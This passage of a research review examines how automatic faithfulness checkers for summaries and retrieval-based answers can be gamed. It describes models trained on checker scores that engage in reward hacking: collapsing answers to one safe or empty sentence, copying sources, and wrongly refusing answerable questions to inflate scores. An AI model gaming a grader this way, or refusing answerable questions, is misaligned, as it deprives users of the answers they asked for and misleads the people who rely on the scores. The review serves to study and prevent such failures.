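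The sentence-by-sentence workers agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They still missed 25 unfaithful summaries. High agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that they have found the errors, and this applies to the agreement rates that OpenAI's researchers used to defend their 2020 labels. But OpenAI's labelers read posts that were much shorter than these stories, and stories are unusually hard to judge because so much depends on interpretation. Merging labels can only add errors, so the count may include a few doubtful ones.

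Nobody trained a summariser in this study, so it shows a weakness in human grading without showing that a model exploits it.

### Checking the raters with language models

Newer studies use language models to look for errors that people missed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators reviewed cases in which models disagreed with the original human labels about unsupported content. Those labels had come from majority votes among several experts. The adjudicators usually sided with the models, especially when a model had explained its reasoning and marked the passage in question.

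Persuasion may explain part of that preference. When GPT-4 suggested errors to the workers in Subbiah and colleagues' study, they sometimes accepted bad suggestions. In one case they agreed that a character was not the victim of a curse because the curse named her father, although she says in the story that she was cursed to live as she does. Adjudicating a well-argued accusation is much like evaluating a well-argued wrong answer.

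People and models also disagree about how errors are distributed. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled faithful even though five model judges had all flagged at least one sentence. On one benchmark, people labelling sentence by sentence found a mixture of faithful and unfaithful sentences in only 4% of summaries, while the models found a mixture in 47%. The human figure comes from a sample of about 25 summaries, so it may represent a single summary. The difference is still too wide to assume that either set of labels is correct and grade the other against it.

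Raters can also make the opposite mistake and reject statements that the source supports. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers hired 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short highlights written from longer descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks, and many marked too much as wrong. The researchers suspect that workers counted information as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the long source. Such raters would favour copied sentences, which are easy to match to the source, over accurate paraphrases whose evidence is hard to find, much as OpenAI suspected of its labelers in 2019.

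## Empty sentences that raise automatic faithfulness scores

Human raters miss errors when the source is long, time is short or the wording sounds confident. An automatic checker can compare every sentence of a summary with the source at little cost. But in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) raised the scores of several widely used checkers by adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses". These phrases did not raise the scores given by a general language model prompted to check summaries, though that model had a different weakness.

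### Running one sentence through an entailment checker

Entailment checkers use a model trained for natural language inference (NLI). Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a summary, the checker uses text from the source as the premise and text from the summary as the hypothesis.

Suppose a summary of the Harwick bridge story includes the sentence "Tom Reed had warned about heavy lorries." In the story, the engineer Dana Price gave that warning, and Reed is a baker. The program compares the sentence with each source sentence in turn (these scores are invented):

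| Source sentence, shortened | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge for repairs | 0.01 |
| Dana Price had warned that the bridge might not carry heavy lorries safely | 0.06 |
| Tom Reed said the closure could ruin the shops | 0.02 |

The program keeps the highest score, 0.06, so the sentence counts as unsupported. With "Dana Price" in place of "Tom Reed", the middle score might be 0.97.

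Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, showed why the program needs to split the texts. They gave an NLI model a whole document and a three-sentence summary at once, and it put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. Comparing each summary sentence with each of the four source sentences gave these scores:

| Summary sentence | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Highest |
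|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the three highest scores in the last column, which gives the summary 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the score to 0.985.

A writer can also raise the average without removing the error. If a summary has $n$ sentences with an average score of $s$, adding $k$ sentences that each score $e$ changes the average to

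$$\frac{ns + ke}{n + k}$$

Adding one sentence that scores 0.99 would raise the example's score from 0.67 to 0.75, and adding five would raise it to 0.87, even though the summary would still contain the false sentence.

Another version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all of a summary sentence's scores, but still averages over the summary's sentences. It reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six human-labeled sets of summaries.

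A checker that compares summary sentences with single source sentences also favours copying. It would tend to score the accurate paraphrase of the bridge story low because no single source sentence entails everything in it, whereas a copied sentence would match its original almost perfectly.

### Questions, purpose-built models and prompts

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, check a summary by asking questions about it. One model writes questions whose answers are names and nouns in the summary, and another answers them from the source. For "Who had warned about heavy lorries?", the summary's answer would be "Tom Reed" and the source's would be "Dana Price". The two answers share no words, so the question scores 0. The precision score is the average over all the questions:

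$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_1(a_i, b_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions drawn from the summary, $a_i$ is the summary's answer to question $i$, and $b_i$ is the answer that the second model finds in the source. $F_1$ measures shared words, as it does in ROUGE, so a correct answer can score 0 if it is worded differently. For example, "ACL" scores 0 against "Association for Computational Linguistics".

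QuestEval also generates questions from the source and estimates whether the summary answers them, giving important questions more weight. This recall score measures coverage, so "A council made a decision about a bridge" should score low. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a set of news summaries, including recall lowered the correlation with human ratings of consistency from 0.465 to 0.420, but raised the correlation with ratings of relevance from 0.222 to 0.392.

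Other checkers are models trained to compare texts. AlignScore was trained on data for several tasks, including entailment and question answering, while UniEval answers yes-or-no questions about the summary. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model trained partly on artificial examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, and then wrote a document containing all these sentences. Leaving out one of the sentences usually produced a document that did not support the claim.

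Training on both kinds of document teaches the model to combine evidence and to check every part of a sentence. For example, one summary of an interview says airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed only about labor, so one of the sentence's four component facts is wrong. The best of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost. It gives a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 normally counts as supported.

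A general language model can do the same job if its prompt explains how to score. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring consistency from 1 to 5. A summary gets 5 if the article fully supports every claim, and 3 if the summary contains one clear distortion or unsupported claim. The vague sentence about a council and a bridge would qualify for a 5. Ramprasad and Wallace tested a checker of this type, ChatGPT-DA ("direct assessment"), which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

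### Easy and hard summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace wanted to know how much the checkers depended on surface cues. They trained a small neural network to predict human judgments of faithfulness from features such as shared words, shared names and the amount of new vocabulary. They then applied it to other summaries and sorted those summaries by whether its prediction was right and how far its predicted probability was from 0.5.

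A summary was medium if the network's confidence was in the bottom 20%. The rest were easy if the network was right and hard if it was wrong. In the hard group, then, surface cues pointed towards the wrong answer, as they might for a sentence copied from the source with one name changed.

All six checkers were worse at separating faithful from unfaithful summaries in the hard group than in the easy one. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined sharply, while UniEval, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA declined less. The 2024 version of the paper reported that a small network using only surface features was competitive with the checkers, though it had the advantage of training on human labels.

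Some of the decline may come from incorrect human labels. If people labeled an unfaithful summary as faithful, the network and a good checker could both correctly predict that it was unfaithful, and both would be marked wrong. Such summaries would collect in the hard group. People miss enough errors when labeling for this to matter, but we can't tell from the sorting alone how much of the decline it explains.

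### Corrections and harmless edits

A more direct test is to change a summary and see whether its score changes. Ramprasad and Wallace compared summaries with known errors to versions that people had minimally corrected. They also had GPT-4 write versions with harmless changes, such as synonyms or simpler sentences. A good checker should give the corrected version a higher score than the original and the others about the same score.

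Correcting errors did not meaningfully raise scores from QuestEval or SummaC-Conv. MiniCheck and UniEval scores responded to corrections, but they often fell when GPT-4 added negation without changing the meaning. For example, "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" became a statement that the author "did not realize" the test "was not on the day they thought". ChatGPT-DA was the most reliable. It consistently scored corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed little after harmless edits.

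Another edit added an accurate but irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary that contained an error. Most of the checkers gave the longer summary a much higher score, though QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA did not. In many cases, adding the irrelevant sentence raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. An increase is legitimate if the score measures the share of supported sentences, but the longer summary still contains the same false statement.

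### Adding "the document discusses"

The researchers then looked for text that would raise scores without adding any facts. They took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each checker and found word pairs that were unusually common in them, including "the document" and "document discusses". From these they made the incomplete sentence "The document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary was faithful, with slightly different wording for each checker. They scored these phrases alone and at the end of real summaries.

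Ramprasad and Wallace's published examples, which they describe as cherry-picked, show how large the effect can be:

| Checker | Original summary | Its score | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding offers benefits in terms of confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
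| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The MiniCheck example used "The document discusses", and the others used the assertion of faithfulness. For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined text's score is almost exactly the average of its two parts' scores, so averaging alone could explain the increase. If MiniCheck does average this way, adding the fragment twice would raise the score to about 0.66, above the usual pass mark. SummaC-Conv and AlignScore scored the combined text above the average, so the phrase must also have affected those scores in some other way.

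The average effects were smaller. For all four checkers in the table, a phrase by itself scored more than 0.2 above the original summaries, and adding it to a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. QuestEval's scores barely changed, apparently because the phrases led to extra questions that only added noise. ChatGPT-DA's scores fell, and when the researchers asked the model to explain its scores, it sometimes identified the added phrase as misleading.

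To compare these gains with real progress, Ramprasad and Wallace measured, on 115 pairs of documents and summaries, how much higher the checkers scored summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini than those from smaller ones such as Llama-7B and BART. Replacing a summary with an empty phrase raised scores three to eight times as much as switching to a larger model, particularly with SummaC-Conv and the purpose-built checkers. Adding the phrase to an existing summary raised scores about as much as switching. A developer who saw only the score could therefore mistake the effect of a stock phrase for an improvement in the summariser.

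The effect on scores depends on which sentence is used. All the checkers gave lower scores to summaries ending in "In any case, understanding complex topics requires a multifaceted approach." The sentence "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ" raised scores from MiniCheck and UniEval but lowered them from SummaC-Conv and AlignScore. ChatGPT-DA was also vulnerable to that sentence, but only when the sentence replaced the whole summary.

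People added all these phrases by hand, so the experiment shows a weakness in the checkers but not that any summariser learned to exploit it. One objection is that the checkers weren't trained on such odd text, so nobody should expect sensible scores. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these checkers as suitable for any document and summary. The objection is also weaker if a checker supplies a training reward, because over-optimised policies can produce text unlike anything the grader has seen, as OpenAI's 2020 experiment showed.

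### When the source contradicts the model's knowledge

Most of the added phrases had little effect on ChatGPT-DA's scores, but the metric sometimes relied on what GPT-4o-mini had learned in training instead of on the source. To measure this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. Each claim has a false variant and a document rewritten to support that variant.

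The model scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the document was accurate, and in 3.1% when the document contradicted the model's knowledge. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported claims was also sharply narrower when the document contradicted the model's knowledge (p < 0.001). In these cases, the unsupported claim was true in the real world. For example, if the document said that water has a smell, the unsupported claim could be "Water is odorless."

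An error rate of 3.1% is still low, and the test used sources deliberately rewritten to be false. The problem matters more for fiction, myths and facts that have changed since the model's training. The researchers also had GPT score summaries with and without their sources, and the distributions of scores were similar. They took this as another sign that the model relies on its own knowledge. This evidence is weaker, because the distributions can look alike even if many individual summaries receive different scores.

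### Trivial claims in biographies

Some checkers split a text into small claims and report the share that evidence supports, known as factual precision. FActScore, a widely used example, checks biographies against Wikipedia. It measures truth rather than faithfulness to a supplied source, but trivial claims can raise either kind of score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

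They trained two models, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies like this. One version of each model learned to state obvious facts and another to repeat easy ones.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
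| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Writing obvious facts raised Mistral's score by 29 percentage points and raised GPT-2's score above that of Mistral's ordinary biographies. Repetition worked badly for GPT-2, possibly because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before repeating it can help. In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half the supported claims in Mistral's biographies false. Adding enough empty or repetitive sentences to these biographies raised their scores above those of the originals.

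The researchers trained these models on examples they had designed to be empty, and did not use FActScore as the reward. The experiment shows that models can easily learn to write this way and that such writing scores well, but not that training on the score would lead them to it.

CORE, the researchers' remedy, filters the claims before checking them. It starts from statements that are nearly always true of the subject, such as "this person exists". It then weights each claim $c$ by how little these trivial statements $h$ suggest it:

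$$w(c) = \min_h\, -\log p(c \mid h)$$

A claim's weight is 0.01 if a trivial statement gives it a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the probability is only 0.01. CORE selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another, and leaves out claims that the trivial statements already entail. Ten copies of "Biden is a human" would earn nothing. But a biography with only one specific, true fact could still score 100%, because CORE doesn't measure how much it omits.

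The program that splits a text into claims can also create trivial ones. "James was born in 1998" might become "James was born" and "1998 exists", which are both almost certain to pass. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives such claims a score of 0 for clarity when it grades the splitting. This keeps the splitter from creating them, but the summary itself can still contain trivial statements.

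### Penalties for saying too little

*ScholarSum* (2026), on summarising scientific papers, multiplies the MiniCheck score by a penalty for short summaries. If the summary has $c$ tokens and the reference has $r$, the penalty factor is

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1, & c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c}, & c < r \end{cases}$$

If the 37-word paraphrase of the bridge story is the reference and each word counts as a token, the eight-word vague sentence would have a factor of about 0.03, which would reduce a support score of 0.99 to less than 0.03. But five copies of the sentence would total 40 words and avoid the penalty. The formula penalizes short summaries, but it doesn't measure whether the extra words in longer ones add information.

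Models can also score well by refusing to answer, because a model that refuses every question makes no unsupported statements and gets a faithfulness score of 100%. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested how well models find facts in long texts. A prompt telling the models not to make things up pushed most of them close to perfect faithfulness scores, but ChatGPT-5-mini's high scores occurred exactly where it had stopped finding the facts. A real model produced these empty outputs, though because of a prompt and not a reward.

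Deleting text can also raise faithfulness scores. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways of fixing 916 answers in which a detector had flagged unsupported content. Removing the flagged claims reduced unsupported content the most, according to judges from three families of language models. Rewriting the claims left more errors but preserved the most content. The judges' estimates of the size of the improvements differed considerably, and nobody asked readers which versions they found more useful.

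### Newer checkers and longer documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the harmless edits on summaries of science-fiction stories, legal judgments and scientific papers, using a newer, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. Its scores changed very little after most edits, but it still had trouble with negation, especially in legal text. One test added an irrelevant sentence from the source, but none added a phrase without content, so the paper doesn't show whether "the document discusses" would still raise the newer version's scores.

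The amount of source text a checker receives can affect its scores more than any of these edits. For each summary sentence, Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the most similar source sentences and scored the summary sentence against each one. Adding the two sentences on either side of each retrieved sentence raised AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60. They had no human judgments to show which scores were more accurate.

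A checker's accuracy also depends on the test data. The newer MiniCheck ranked highest on the benchmark introduced with the original model, but MiniCheck 7B did poorly on the sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for detecting unsupported content, therefore treats a reported score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with one another and often misjudged a system's accuracy. The checkers were also biased against heavily paraphrased text and statements that drew on distant parts of the source.

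## Models rewarded for supported sentences

Ramprasad and Wallace added their empty phrases by hand, so they could not show whether a model would learn to write such phrases to get a higher score. Other researchers have trained models directly on a checker's verdicts. These models made fewer unsupported statements, but some did so by dropping details, copying the source or writing almost nothing.

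### Entailment as the reward for a summariser

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used about 200,000 BBC news articles, with the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source. Journalists often put facts in the opening sentence that they don't repeat later, so a model that imitates these summaries learns to add facts the source lacks.

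The researchers first trained Google's T5 model to imitate the summaries, then trained it further on scores from an entailment classifier. The reward for summary $y$ of article $x$ was

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\log p_{\text{ent}}(x,y) + \alpha \log\frac{\pi^{\text{SL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ent}}$ is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. Its logarithm is −0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and −2.30 when it is 0.1. The second term is a KL penalty, with $\pi^{\text{SL}}$ as the starting model and $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ as the policy in training. Raising $\alpha$ strengthens this penalty.

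The table compares two versions of the 11-billion-parameter model, with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and 0.1. The version with the weaker penalty also sampled words more randomly, so $\alpha$ is not the only difference. Three people rated each summary of 100 test articles.

| Measure | Starting model | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reward's classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
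| Score from a question-based checker not used in training | 41.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Fully supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, the reward doubled the number of summaries that people rated as fully supported, and it also raised scores from the checker that was not used in training. Copying increased only slightly, with a measure close to the average length of copied runs rising from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

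The summaries did become 18% shorter, and Roit and colleagues found that length kept falling as they weakened the penalty, because the policy learned to mention fewer details. The raters had little reason to object, since they were asked whether a summary captured the main idea and left out inessential details, but not whether it was missing useful secondary ones. The fall in ROUGE-1 is weak evidence of lost information, because people rated only 23.6% of the reference summaries as fully supported.

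### Details lost during training

Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed between two points in training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the later summary omitted a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. One early summary reported two arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park. The later version kept the arrests and the death but left out the suspected crime. It also changed the boy's age from three to four, and the classifier labeled this version supported.

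In 13 cases, the model with the stronger penalty replaced a specific description with a broader one. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Some of the lost details may have been false, in which case removing them made the summary more faithful. The researchers didn't count how many were accurate.

The effect was much stronger in a small model. With the same settings, the 220-million-parameter version of T5 learned to write summaries about half as long as the references. The researchers call this reward hacking and suggest that larger models may adapt better to a new reward. A larger starting model may also assign a lower probability to uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty discourages them more.

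Even the best model still made many errors, because the classifier couldn't detect them. For 39 of the 100 test articles, most raters said the summary wasn't fully supported. In 28 of these cases, the model had added a detail such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post he had held but that the article didn't mention. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so training on its scores didn't penalize them.

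### How copying raises the reward

A longer text gives a model more ways to raise the share of supported sentences. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The task resembles summarising the passages for someone with a particular question. The researchers prompted the models to use only the passages and to answer in their own words.

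The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored at 0.5 or higher. Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fell within runs of five or more consecutive words from the passages, and called all other sentences authored.

Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and the rest authored. Let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker supports, and let $\rho = n_c/n$ be the copied share. The reward is then

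$$R = (1-\rho)\,s_a + \rho\,s_c$$

The first term comes from the authored sentences, which make up a share $1-\rho$ of the answer, and the second from the copied ones. Collecting the terms that contain $\rho$ gives

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than authored ones, $s_c - s_a$ is positive and more copying raises the reward. Suppose the support rate is 0.80 for authored sentences and 0.95 for copied ones. With 40% of the sentences copied, the reward is $0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.860$. With 70% copied, it is 0.905, although the model writes no more accurately. To reach 0.905 while still copying 40%, the model would have to raise the support rate of its own sentences from 0.80 to 0.875.

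Before any of this training, Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from each of four models. The checker rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and the set of questions. On the ASQA question set, it rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones from Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

The checker's preference for copied text is partly justified, because copying does make answers more accurate. In an existing collection of answers, people had marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and only 1.9% of copied ones. Copying also improved accuracy for the 2019 summariser, which learned from people's choices to copy.

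Some researchers therefore encourage copying. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to prefer answers built from passages of the source. They argue that a copied passage is its own evidence, which matters in fields such as medicine, where doctors and patients may not be able to spot an error. Trained on only 365 examples, their version of Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% accuracy on questions whose passages contradicted common knowledge, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method.

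Long and colleagues also selected their training examples for relevance to the question and for fluency. A reward for support alone measures neither, so a model can increase it by copying a source sentence that doesn't answer the question.

### One model, five ways of training

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways, using only the support reward and any penalties named in the table's first column. The table shows results on 948 ASQA questions not used in training. "Empty" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker also accepts when given the question without any passages. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the model's answer.

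| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
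| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

With plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum while answers shrank from 74 words to 14, about the length of one sentence. The model wrote no sentence of its own in 81% of the answers. Exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6, so the answers lost many of the facts people had asked for. Since the starting model was the same and training did not use exact match, this is strong evidence of reward hacking.

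Copying can't explain the whole rise in the reward. At the support rates measured before training, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score about 95.8 on average. The trained model scored 98.9, so it must also have become better at choosing sentences that the checker would accept. Writing one safe sentence is an easy way to do this, because the reward is an average and one supported sentence scores 100%, the same as ten.

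The same training had a different effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Its answers fell to an average of eight words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Only 4.6% of its words were copied. The reward reached 99.8 while exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. The experiments with hand-written phrases had not shown a model learning to write empty sentences by training on a checker's score, as this one did.

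DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, also increased copying. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only pairs in which both answers copied almost the same amount. The copied share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%, so a preference for better-supported answers was enough to make the model copy more from the passages.

### Penalties and extra rewards

The KL penalty kept copying close to its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the share of empty sentences rose. Pham and colleagues argue that no strength of penalty would solve the problem. In theory, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ leads towards the policy

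$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. They used $\beta = 0.04$. If one answer has a reward of 0.905 and another 0.860, the formula multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^{0.045/0.04}$, or about 3. The formula contains nothing about how the first answer earned its extra reward. A larger $\beta$ would reduce copying, but also any real improvement. They did not train with other values to check. Roit and colleagues' stronger penalty did preserve most of the length of their summaries while support improved, so a penalty may still give a useful compromise.

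The copy penalty subtracted up to 0.071 from the reward, depending on how much of the answer was copied. Pham and colleagues chose this amount to match the difference in support rates, so that copying would earn no more than writing in the model's own words. The model then copied much less, but declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. A sentence saying that the passages do not contain the answer copies nothing, and the average reward was 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals.

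Many such refusals were wrong. Pham and colleagues trained four models with this penalty, and in 47% of their refusals, a language-model judge found that the passages answered the question at least in part. One question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery, yet a smaller Qwen model trained with the copy penalty replied that the passages didn't give the rate.

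Rewarding the model for more detail gives it another way to game the score. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions without a supplied source. Their checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. If $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number supported, the basic reward was $F/(T+1)$. An answer with one claim, if supported, scores 0.5, and an answer with ten supported claims scores 0.91, so this formula already favours longer answers slightly.

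| Reward | Supported claims, share | Supported claims, number | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, plus detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, plus relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The preferences in the last column are GPT-4o's. The reward for detail raised the accuracy and number of claims, but it made the answers less useful because the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It said that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They largely solved this problem by adding a reward for answers that a language model judged better than the starting model's, but this second judge may have weaknesses of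 its own.

### One score for the whole answer

The training method contributes to these problems too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics. GRPO uses a single score for the whole answer and gives every token the same advantage. This makes some sense in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a solution, but in an answer with several independent sentences, good and bad sentences get the same advantage.

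Suppose two model answers about the Harwick bridge each have three sentences, two of which are accurate and in the model's own words. The remaining sentence in answer A is copied from the story, and the one in answer B wrongly calls Tom Reed the engineer. The support reward is 1 for A and 2/3 for B. The mean is 0.833 and the standard deviation is 0.167, so every sentence in A gets an advantage of +1 and every sentence in B gets −1. Training makes the copied sentence more likely and B's two accurate sentences less likely. If B had left out the false sentence, it would also have scored 1.

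Pham and colleagues checked how often this happens in the answers they had sampled before training. GRPO would have no effect on many sentences, because their answers score exactly the group average. Among the rest, it would make 72.0% of copied sentences more likely, compared with 75.5% of those that were authored, informative and supported, 58.8% of empty ones and only 20.7% of unsupported ones. The method can therefore still teach a model to avoid errors, but it barely distinguishes good writing from copying.

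*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. If a few wrong tokens give an answer a low score, training also discourages all the correct ones, and the model may learn to write shorter and more cautious answers. In answers to financial questions, only 2.8% of tokens on average were wrong, but nearly 95% of groups of eight answers included at least one with an error.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to score individual tokens. If an answer has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported one gets $N^-/N^+$. With two wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, the supported tokens get +0.05 each, and the total is zero. Tokens in an answer with no errors all score zero, so there is no incentive to pad it with safe facts. They report that this method produced more faithful answers than any other training method they tried. However,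 copied claims count as supported, so copying still earns a positive score whenever the answer also contains an error.

*Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that over a long training run, the instability finer scores introduce may outweigh their benefits.

### Credit only for what the model writes

Pham and colleagues' own remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests:

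- Fewer than half of its words are copied from the passages.
- The checker doesn't accept it from the question alone.
- The checker accepts it from the passages.

For a sentence that passes the first two tests, the credit depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

The reward is zero when the checker's probability is 0.5 or less, 0.26 at 0.6, 0.68 at 0.8 and 0.99 at 0.99. A sentence that the checker barely accepts therefore gets a much smaller reward than one it scores as nearly certain.

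ASC then compares each sentence's credit with the credits of all the sentences in the group, whichever answer they belong to. In the bridge example, assume for simplicity that the four good sentences earn 1 each and that the copied sentence and the false one earn 0. The mean is then 0.667 and the standard deviation is 0.471.

| Sentences | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
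| Answer A, two accurate and authored | +1 | +0.71 |
| Answer A, one copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| Answer B, two accurate and authored | −1 | +0.71 |
| Answer B, one false | −1 | −1.41 |

A sentence that fails any of the tests always has the lowest advantage in its group. Unlike in GRPO, leaving out the false sentence would not raise the advantage of B's other sentences.

### Fewer errors and more written sentences

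Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 billion to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. They measured errors with Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that was also not used in training. ASC lowered the share of authored sentences with errors by a median of 38% across the 20 combinations of model and question set. It raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by 46%, as measured by a smaller version of MiniCheck.

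For Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five sets, the error rate fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, while supported authored sentences rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. Copying fell from 28% to 22% of words, and answers grew from 97 to 109 words. Exact match on ASQA barely changed, from 45.5 before training to 44.9 after.

Like ASC, other methods reduced errors. The KL penalty, the copy penalty and a plain reward for each supported sentence cut them by 31% to 36% at the median, but usually with more copying, more refusals, emptier sentences or shorter answers. Pham and colleagues left a result out of their ranking if copying, refusals or empty sentences had risen by more than 3 percentage points, or if length had fallen below 85% of the original. Under this rule, ASC had the lowest error rate in 18 of 20 cases. If rises of up to 10 points are allowed, that falls to 8, though ASC never broke the rule at any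 setting they tried.

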